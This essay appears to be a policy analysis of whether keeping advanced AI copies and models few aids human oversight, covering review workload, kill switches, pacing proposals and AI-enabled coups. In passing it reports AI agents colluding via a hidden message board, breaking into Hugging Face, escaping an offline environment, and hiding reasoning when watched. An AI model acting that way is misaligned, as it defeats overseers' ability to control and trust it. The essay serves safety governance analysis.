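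There is also evidence that one person can supervise many machines. IEEE Spectrum describes a study, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one person managed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots. In a particularly hard multi-day exercise, the operators were overloaded only 3% of the time. But they were directing a mission, and nobody suspected the robots of hiding anything. Someone reviewing an AI that may be scheming has to check its work even when it looks fine.

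Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, think it is impractical to set a single number of robots that a person can manage, because that number depends on the task, the interface and how the robots behave. In their experiments, 34 people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and reported the colour of one that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more, and improved when it dropped by as much. A developer that plans to run more copies of a system would therefore do better to add them in small steps, which would at least help the people reviewing their work.

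Long, uneventful supervision is also risky. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that operators who monitor automated systems notice failures later than people doing the work themselves, and need time to work out what state the system is in before they can intervene. This applies even when one operator monitors one machine, so having only a few systems doesn't remove the problem.

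### Approving important steps

Instead of reading everything, people could approve each important decision before a copy acts on it. If every copy reached one such decision an hour, the 1,000 reviewers would have an hour and forty minutes for each decision with 200 copies, and six seconds with 200,000. If the copies worked 30 times faster and reached decisions 30 times as often, those times would fall to three minutes and twenty seconds with 200 copies, and a fifth of a second with 200,000.

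*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents outpace their reviewers. Reviewers come to trust the agents too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve without thinking. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything fails, so a developer could believe that people are still making the decisions when they have stopped.

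An hour and forty minutes is long enough to avoid most of this, but only if reviewers can get the information they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop". Extra time does little for a reviewer whose only source is the copy's own summary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal responsibility for AI agents, cites research finding that oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to do and hard to verify. Subtly corrupting safety research is such a task. A reviewer might be able to check a bank transfer in a few minutes but need more than a week to check an argument about why a training method is safe.

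Approval also slows the copies down. A copy that thinks 30 times faster than a person and waits ten minutes for an answer loses five hours of its own working time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without supervision. A developer with few copies has more reason to accept this burden, because it could not have replaced human labour on a large scale anyway. But it will also want to get as much work as possible out of each copy.

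### Locks and off switches

Fifty copies that each need 10¹⁵ operations a second would run on about 25 H100s at their rated speed, which would fit on a few servers in one locked room. Two hundred thousand would need about 100,000 chips, probably in several buildings, with thousands of staff and customers connecting to them. Each building is another place where somebody could steal the weights, and each connection is another way for a copy to reach the outside world. (If each copy needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, fifty would fill a large data centre with 25,000 chips, so few copies does not always mean a small site.)

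With few copies, the developer can also keep access narrow. It could give each copy a short list of tools and a handful of named users, and record everything that went in or out. Limits this tight would defeat the purpose of a large commercial population, since customers pay for agents that can use their email, files and bank accounts. A small population makes narrow access possible but doesn't guarantee it. In September, a single agent at OpenAI needed only one gap to escape its offline environment. Thieves also need only one copy of the weights, from which they could run as many copies as their own chips allowed.

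A small number of copies is easier to switch off, mostly because a false alarm costs little. If each copy uses about $7 of computing an hour, the estimate for OpenAI's mathematicians, stopping fifty for an hour would waste about $350. Stopping 200,000 would waste $1.4 million, and the disruption to everyone relying on them would cost far more. A security officer with fifty copies could therefore stop them all on a mild suspicion and rehearse doing so every month. Officers who know that a false alarm will cost millions will wait until they are nearly sure.

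Switching off the copies stops them but does not undo what they have already done. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. Fast copies could also do a lot before they are stopped. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run in September after its monitors raised the alarm. In that time, copies thinking at 30 times human speed would have done about 75 hours of work, or nearly two working weeks.

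### What to do with extra time

All the defences so far would help even if developers released a new model every month. Slow development adds another defence because it leaves time to study each model before its successor arrives.

People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023, and sceptics have asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought this a good objection in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong, and that using an extra year or two to improve alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the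 risk.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses Amodei has in mind for the extra time. Developers would work on running their operations without mistakes, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and better tests. Operational mistakes contributed to the July incident. OpenAI's agents had been cooperating since May, and a company with more time might have noticed.

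In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time would be enough. Lifland argues that we are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AIs help with the research, and that getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland also modelled shorter delays. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research, starting in January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout.

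Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop the car. Even on Häggström's deliberately optimistic assumption of six more generations of Claude, the 14-day waits would total only twelve weeks.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that running things well and being moderately cautious will be enough for much more capable ones.

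These critics agree that time is useful but think Amodei is asking for too little. Their objection is much weaker if each model stays at the frontier for three years or more, which is closer to what Lifland wants. A harder problem is that study may stop producing reliable answers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe. Two more years of the same tests would not have answered that question. The time would have to be spent developing new methods, such as reading a model's aims from its internal workings, and nobody knows how long those will take.

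If the models of 2023 were like bacteria, in Amodei's comparison, those of 2026 may be like mice, and only some of the lessons from studying them will carry over to later systems. Researchers will mostly learn about scheming from models that are bad at it, because models that can reliably hide their aims will go undetected.

### Growing the population in steps

Studying a single copy would miss anything that appears only in a group. Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing to address this. It starts with what they call ecological red teaming, which means trying to make larger and larger groups of agents misbehave.

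The tests would measure how the success rate of an attempt to gain resources changes as the group grows, how many further copies the resources could support, and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised copies. The developer would use these measurements to estimate the critical population, and keep the number of copies it runs below that. It would have to repeat the work for each generation of models, because a more capable model has a lower critical population. Crawley and Tanaka also want developers to make the results available for outside oversight.

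Their own example shows how hard the estimate would be. In it, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, and the formula predicts that 64 copies would succeed about 14.3%. To be reasonably sure of detecting a difference that small, a developer would need about 900 trials at each size, and the trials with 64 copies would take nearly 58,000 agent runs. Sampling error would still leave the rate for 64 copies anywhere between about 12% and 16.5%. If the rate for 16 copies were exactly right, the critical population could be as low as 140 or as high as 23,000.

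This uncertainty matters a great deal to a developer that wants to run 10,000 copies, but hardly at all to one that wants to run fifty, since fifty is below the whole range. A developer with few copies can also take the simpler option of testing at full size. It can put fifty or a hundred copies in a sealed environment and see what they do, without a formula to predict how a larger group would behave. OpenAI went far beyond what was known when it jumped to 10,000 copies on Navier–Stokes, whereas a fifty-copy developer might not have to go beyond what it had already tested.

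Large tests are themselves risky. Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University, writing in Down To Earth, point out that the Hugging Face breach happened during a safety test, when the agents took a route that the test's designers had not anticipated. Testing 10,000 copies means running 10,000 copies behind barriers that nobody has tried at that scale. Increasing the number of copies in small steps limits the damage if the barriers fail. It seems sensible to begin with models already in wide use, because testers know how they behave.

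### Fewer AIs to help

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, limiting the number of copies also limits the defenders.

Having few copies of an AI system greatly reduces the amount of safety research the copies can do. A developer with 200,000 copies that assigned only 1% of them to safety would have 2,000 AI researchers, which would do 1,000 copy-years of work in six months. A developer with fifty copies that assigned all of them to safety would get 150 copy-years of work in three years. Its human researchers would have six times as long to think, but much less help from AI.

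Low-quality help is worth less, so a thousand copy-years from a model like GPT-6 Astra, which did worse work on safety research, would be worth less than they sound. Help is also unreliable when the AIs may be misaligned in the area where they are meant to assist, and Lifland calls the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research nebulous. Using AIs to list what might go wrong with a plan seems safer than having them write the code for an experiment, because someone can read the list and discard the bad suggestions. Blanchette and Vaast describe experiments in which AI agents thought of more possible consequences of a plan than human experts did, while the experts supplied context that the agents often missed.

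In cyber defence, how much defenders lose by having few copies depends on whether attackers are limited too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the internet to fill up with attacking and defending agents, and thinks people may need to release their own agents to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. He was discussing a study in which AI worms built on open-weight models completed a full attack about 37% of the time. A rule that kept the most advanced models to fifty copies would not limit older models whose weights are already public. Attackers could run thousands of copies of those, while hospitals and power companies would have to defend themselves with the same old models or with people. If each of the fifty advanced copies checked one program a week for weaknesses, they would check 2,600 a year, far too few to cover the software that a modern country runs on.

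Fewer copies also means fewer AIs to watch the others. This is less of a loss when there are only fifty copies, because people can do much of the watching themselves, whereas with 200,000 only AI monitors can look at most of what happens. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that monitoring agents run the same risks as the agents they watch, and that spotting a problem does not in itself prevent it. A monitor is most useful if it is a different model from the one it checks, so the number of models matters more here than the number of copies.

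### Fewer models to compare

Copies of one model don't help researchers learn whether a training method tends to produce schemers, because they all come from a single training run. Suppose a developer has trained three models by the same method and has somehow established that none of them is scheming. The developer could then say with 95% confidence only that the method produces schemers no more than 63% of the time. After 20 models without a schemer, that limit would fall to 14%. A developer could, and probably should, train many small, cheap models to get more results, but a method that is safe for small models may not be safe for large ones.

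Having few models also changes what happens when one of them has a serious flaw. Imagine that each model has a 10% chance of one. If everybody uses a single model, there is a 10% chance that every system in use is flawed. With ten models that fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one is flawed, and almost no chance that all of them are. (Models built in similar ways would fall somewhere in between.)

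Whether one model or several is safer depends on the danger. If a flaw lets users extract instructions for a biological weapon, a single vulnerable model is enough, so having fewer models lowers the risk of disaster. If the danger is that hospitals, banks and the electricity grid all fail together, variety helps because the unaffected models can keep services running. Variety also helps against a plot that needs every system to take part. A single model has the practical advantage that its developer can fix a flaw everywhere with one update, if the update works.

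People may also depend more on each system when there are few of them. Switching off fifty copies would be very disruptive if a government relied on them for defence planning and had no other model to use. A developer with several models could withdraw a suspect one and let the others take over its work. A small number of systems is therefore easy to switch off only while nothing essential depends on them.

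### Fewer warnings

Large populations of agents misbehave in public more often, which can warn people of the danger. The July incident made a difference partly because it was large and alarming. Amodei named it as one of the two things that persuaded him to call for slower progress, and Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes how people grew far more alarmed as the details came out. Fifty agents would have been much less likely to break into another company and provide that warning.

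Still, numbers alone did not reveal the problem. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI detected the agents' message board only after the attack. Blanchette and Vaast cite 50 years of research on organisations, which has found that warning signs often build up in fragments across departments and never reach anyone who could act. Warnings that cause no harm can even make matters worse, because people take them as evidence that the risk is tolerable. Fifty copies watched by one team would produce fewer warning signs, in fewer places. A developer that had seen only one odd event in three years might also take it more seriously than one that saw two a week.

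Developers can also look for problems without waiting for accidents. Blanchette and Vaast say that most of the recent incidents came to light during evaluations, including three break-ins by Claude at outside organisations and a similar incident at Meta. They argue that companies should use any slowdown to practise imagining failures before they happen. For each agent, a team would ask what it can reach and change, and what would show that one of the team's assumptions no longer held. The team would then repeatedly ask what the agent could do next if it gained access it was never meant to have.

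Evaluations could make up for much of the missing experience, though not all of it, if the developer is willing to run more copies in tests than it runs for its work. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, and people don't test for problems they haven't imagined.

The table shows how each defence changes when a developer runs fifty copies instead of hundreds of thousands, and when the world has one or two advanced models instead of ten or more. Each copy is equally capable in every case. Most entries are inferences, because nobody has compared such worlds directly.

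| Defence | With few copies | With few models |
|---|---|---|
| People watching what AIs do | Better, though much less so if the copies run fast | Slightly better, since reviewers get to know each model |
| Approving important steps | Better, if reviewers can check the facts for themselves | Unchanged |
| Physical security and narrow access | Better | Slightly better, with fewer sets of weights to guard |
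| Switching everything off | Better, unless people have come to depend on the copies | Worse, because no other model can take over the work |
| Time to study each model | Unchanged, since it depends on how fast successors arrive | Better, with more researchers for each model |
| Testing groups before using them | Better, because full-size tests are affordable | Better, with fewer models to test |
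| AI help with safety research | Worse | Worse, because one model's blind spots go unchecked |
| Cyber defence | Worse, especially if attackers can run many older models | Worse, because defenders share the same weaknesses |
| AIs checking other AIs | Worse, though people can do more of the checking | Worse |
| Comparing models to find flaws | Unchanged | Worse |
| Limiting the spread of a single flaw | Slightly better, with fewer systems to repair | Worse, because the flaw may be in every system |
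| Learning from minor incidents | Worse, though evaluations can replace some of them | Worse, with fewer kinds of failure to learn from |

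## Whether slow development and small numbers can be kept up

Nothing currently keeps the number of copies small. OpenAI's chips alone could probably run millions of copies. A world with only fifty would have to come about somehow and then last for years before the extra supervision and study did much good.

Advanced systems could stay scarce by accident, if copies turned out to be as expensive as Ord thought possible or if a war cut off the supply of chips. This scarcity would end as soon as somebody made copies cheaper or the chip supply resumed. Otherwise somebody has to impose a limit, and its effect depends on whether it applies to ability, copies or developers. A limit on ability stops models from improving but lets businesses install the existing ones everywhere. A limit on copies lets developers make each copy more capable. A limit on the number of developers lets the remaining ones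 both improve their models and make more copies. Nearly all the proposals of 2026 concern ability.

### The July letter and Amodei's three steps

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives, and Willison (2026) later put the number of signers at 1,324. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, took pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or in the world, build AIs above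 a specified level of ability. That definition does not limit the number of copies, so a developer could pace the frontier and still run a billion of them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long an advocate of speed, said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach had already led OpenAI to pause its own training. The companies' dilemma has the same structure as the payoff table for two rival AIs. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone lets the others get ahead. Anthropic had already made a similar point, and CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several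 countries to agree.

Amodei's September essay was an attempt to get around this by starting with something one company could do alone. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
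2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need governments to help. (Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back.)
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

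The steps need not happen in order. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, and still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the November sequel.

Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia among the signers, and describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about internal and external safety audits. The White House has since told developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A mild form of the first step now has a deadline, but the other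 two steps have none.

At the end of November the companies made proposals that went further. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Amodei outlined a US law that would include the 60-to-90-day wait that Lifland modelled. It would also have a government agency set thresholds of ability and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, notes that Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. The preference matters for the number of copies because a company that met the safety requirements could run as many as its chips allowed, whereas a cap on computing power could limit copies too if it covered the running of models.

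### What the critics say

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Others doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches its essays. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Amodei's later outline is stronger than that draft, which suggests that the criticism or the summer's events had some effect.

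David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Large laboratories can absorb fixed costs of audits and assessments that small ones can't. If Sacks is right, the law would reduce the number of developers as a side effect, but not the number of copies of AI systems.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a more practical problem. Anthropic said that it had postponed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, but nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Embedded evaluators could answer the complaint about dates, because they would see the training calendar. The complaint about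 continued releases is harder to answer. Anthropic has also put the general release of newer frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, but customers can keep running ever more copies of the models it has already released.

### Bills, a compact and a treaty

In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act is the proposal closest to a legal limit on the speed of AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a floor on which states could build. According to the main passage, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, a federal testing centre could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or limit the inputs they use to develop them, and keep a set level of human oversight.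 Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Copies that do AI research are arguably an input to development, so the centre might be able to cap those. It would have no obvious power over copies that answer emails or write software for customers.

The bill's sponsors are still collecting comments on the text. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the bounds could apply from about July 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in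 the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, a united Democratic party would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join it.

California may move sooner. The governor has recommended giving the state authority to cap the computing power a company devotes to AIs doing AI research, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that AI might be able to do essentially all the work of building its successors by summer 2027, and that the companies could not move their researchers out of the state in time to avoid the rules. The cap would work almost like a limit on the number of AI copies, because the computing power available for research determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

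Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, none of which limits AI's abilities, the number of copies or the number of developers. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check them. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, but he conceded that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an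 AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed a much stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and require supervision of runs above 10²². Owners would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and inspectors would monitor its use. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for this did not exist.

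The two thresholds complement each other. Sixteen H100s at their rated speed would need about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, and in practice longer, so nobody could train a banned model quickly on chips that inspectors didn't know about. The same 16 chips could run at most about 32 copies of a model that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. So the treaty would keep hidden populations very small, while declared data centres could go on running millions of copies of existing models. Its weak point is undeclared chips. US officials concluded in 2026 that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

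The table shows what each proposal would limit. The last row is Crawley and Tanaka's proposal to increase the number of agents in steps.

| Proposal | Ability | Copies | Developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Prepares the tools for a limit | No | No | A request to the US government |
| Amodei's steps and outline law | Yes, with thresholds and a waiting period | No | No, though the costs may deter small firms | Evaluators at work in Anthropic |
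| SAFE AI Act | Yes, if the testing centre uses its power | Perhaps those doing AI research | No | Discussion draft |
| California's recommendations | Indirectly, by slowing AI research | In effect, those doing AI research | No | Before the legislature |
| Manchester Compact | No | No | No | Planned for 2027 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Only on undeclared chips | In effect, nobody may build the strongest models | No government has adopted it |
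| Population pacing | No | Yes | No | Academic proposal |

Almost no proposals would keep the number of AI copies small. Those with political support would slow the growth in AI systems' abilities, but the number of copies would be large and still growing.

### One project or several

Some people want to limit the number of developers, in the extreme case to one, but for different reasons. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international body with the exclusive right to build advanced AI, while everyone else observed a moratorium. In 2024, the commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A project like the consortium might run a few copies very carefully, while one built to win a race would probably run as many as it could.

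The best argument for merging is that it would allow a longer pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company that pauses alone for more than a few months loses its place. A single American project could pause for six to 12 months before a Chinese rival drew level, and its members would no longer be racing one another. This would help, but Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. A pause that long would require a deal that included China.

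A joint project would also have only one set of weights to protect, in fewer buildings and with a government's help, but it would be a more tempting target. Despite the Manhattan Project's extraordinary secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Soviet Union enough information for it to test a close copy of the American bomb in 1949, four years after the original. The Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium first, whereas somebody who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run the model.

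In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought argued tentatively against merging Western projects, mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power. It found the effects on racing and security uncertain, since a single Western project might alarm China into racing harder. A single project would also leave nobody with a rival model to compare or fall back on. On balance, having several developers under common rules looks better, but only if the rules slow all of them. Otherwise, developers a few months apart would be racing one another.

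### People who control the few systems

The danger Forethought had in mind comes from people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI could do the work of those who would have refused.

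Davidson and colleagues describe three things that would make this easier. A leader might give important jobs to AIs, including military robots, that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone with access to a model's training might give it a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to the successors it helped to build. Or a few people might have exclusive use of AIs far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

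With only fifty copies, the risk that plotters could use AI to replace an army or a civil service almost disappears, because they would still need thousands of willing people. The risk of a secret loyalty, where a model is trained to covertly serve someone, depends mostly on the number of models. If the ministries, the army and the banks all use one model, tampering with a single training run affects all of them, whereas corrupting ten models from ten developers would take ten conspiracies. But a secret loyalty would have limited reach if there were only fifty copies.

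Exclusive access is a greater risk when there are fewer copies, because a dozen people can more easily keep them all and outsiders have more trouble finding out what they can do. The advantage this gives the group depends on how capable each copy is. Fifty AI advisers as good as human experts would give a would-be dictator little that money can't already buy, except that human advisers sometimes leak to the press. If each copy were far better than any human strategist, sole use of them might be decisive, and nobody outside the group could ask an equally capable system how to respond.

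One objection is that the plotters might not stay in charge for long. If the AI were misaligned, a coup would give it offices, robots and data centres that it could not have gained alone, and the human leader might soon be a figurehead. This makes the danger greater. It also gives ambitious people a selfish reason to want well-aligned AI, although someone close to power may not stop to consider it.

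The remedies have drawbacks too. Davidson and colleagues suggest training AIs to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access among several companies and branches of government. Sharing access adds users and places from which somebody could steal the weights, which undoes some of the benefit of having few copies. An AI that refuses a president's illegal orders has to judge for itself which orders are illegal, while many safety researchers want AIs to accept correction and shutdown without argument. These two aims are probably compatible if the AI may decline a task but never resists being switched off, though a president bent on a coup would then switch it off and retrain it.

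The same worry applies to whoever enforces a limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never discussed aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. An agency that decides who may train or run advanced systems could favour its friends or the president. Splitting the power among an agency, the courts and several countries would help, but it would also slow every decision, including the decision to stop a dangerous model.

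### What would end the small numbers

Theft could end slow development and small numbers fastest. If a model's weights take up a terabyte, copying them over a connection of one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours, and the typical company takes 10 days to notice an intruder, according to the figure Air and colleagues cite. A thief with 10,000 H100s could then run nearly 20,000 copies of a model that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, regardless of any cap the original developer observed. Nobody can say when a theft might happen. Anthropic postponed its training run partly to protect the next model's weights better, so it evidently did not think its existing protection was good enough. Several years of slow development would give developers time to improve their protection.

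If one American company stopped improving its models, others could reach the same ability in a few months, and Chinese developers could in six to 12 months. If everybody slowed to a third of the present speed, Chinese developers would need 18 months to three years. If a rule slowed only American companies, the time would fall somewhere between these two estimates. Lifland and colleagues argue that such a rule would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. That seems right for some of China's progress, though it is unclear how much, and the rest would continue.

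No one can recall a model once its weights are public. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight models some months behind the frontier. The leading one on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had made public a month earlier. If the leading companies froze their models at today's ability and Moonshot faced no restrictions, open models might well catch up within a year. Anyone with enough chips could then decide how many copies to run.

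One way to catch up is to train a model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic wants a crackdown on companies that do this on an industrial scale. Running only a few copies of the stronger model gives real protection, because it limits how much output there is to train on. Fifty copies writing 40 tokens a second produce about 170 million tokens a day, and would need about two years to write as much as OpenAI's agents did in 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations. The developer could also choose who saw any of the output. But a model that is already capable can improve a lot from a few answers. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model and made it much better at competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, few enough chips that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep them without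 declaring them.

The most ordinary threat to keeping numbers small is that customers want more copies. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball says that developers recover much of the enormous cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies a government might approve.

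A developer limited to fifty copies would earn roughly $3.2 million a year if they ran nonstop at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. The developer could charge far more for the only copies in the world, perhaps enough to cover that cost if they were designing drugs or chips. But it would also have a compute overhang, with enough unused capacity to run many more copies, and OpenAI showed in September that a company can have thousands at work within days of deciding to. A government could afford to leave that capacity unused for three years, as it pays for weapons it hopes never to fire. A company with shareholders probably would not do so unless the law required it and bound its competitors as well.
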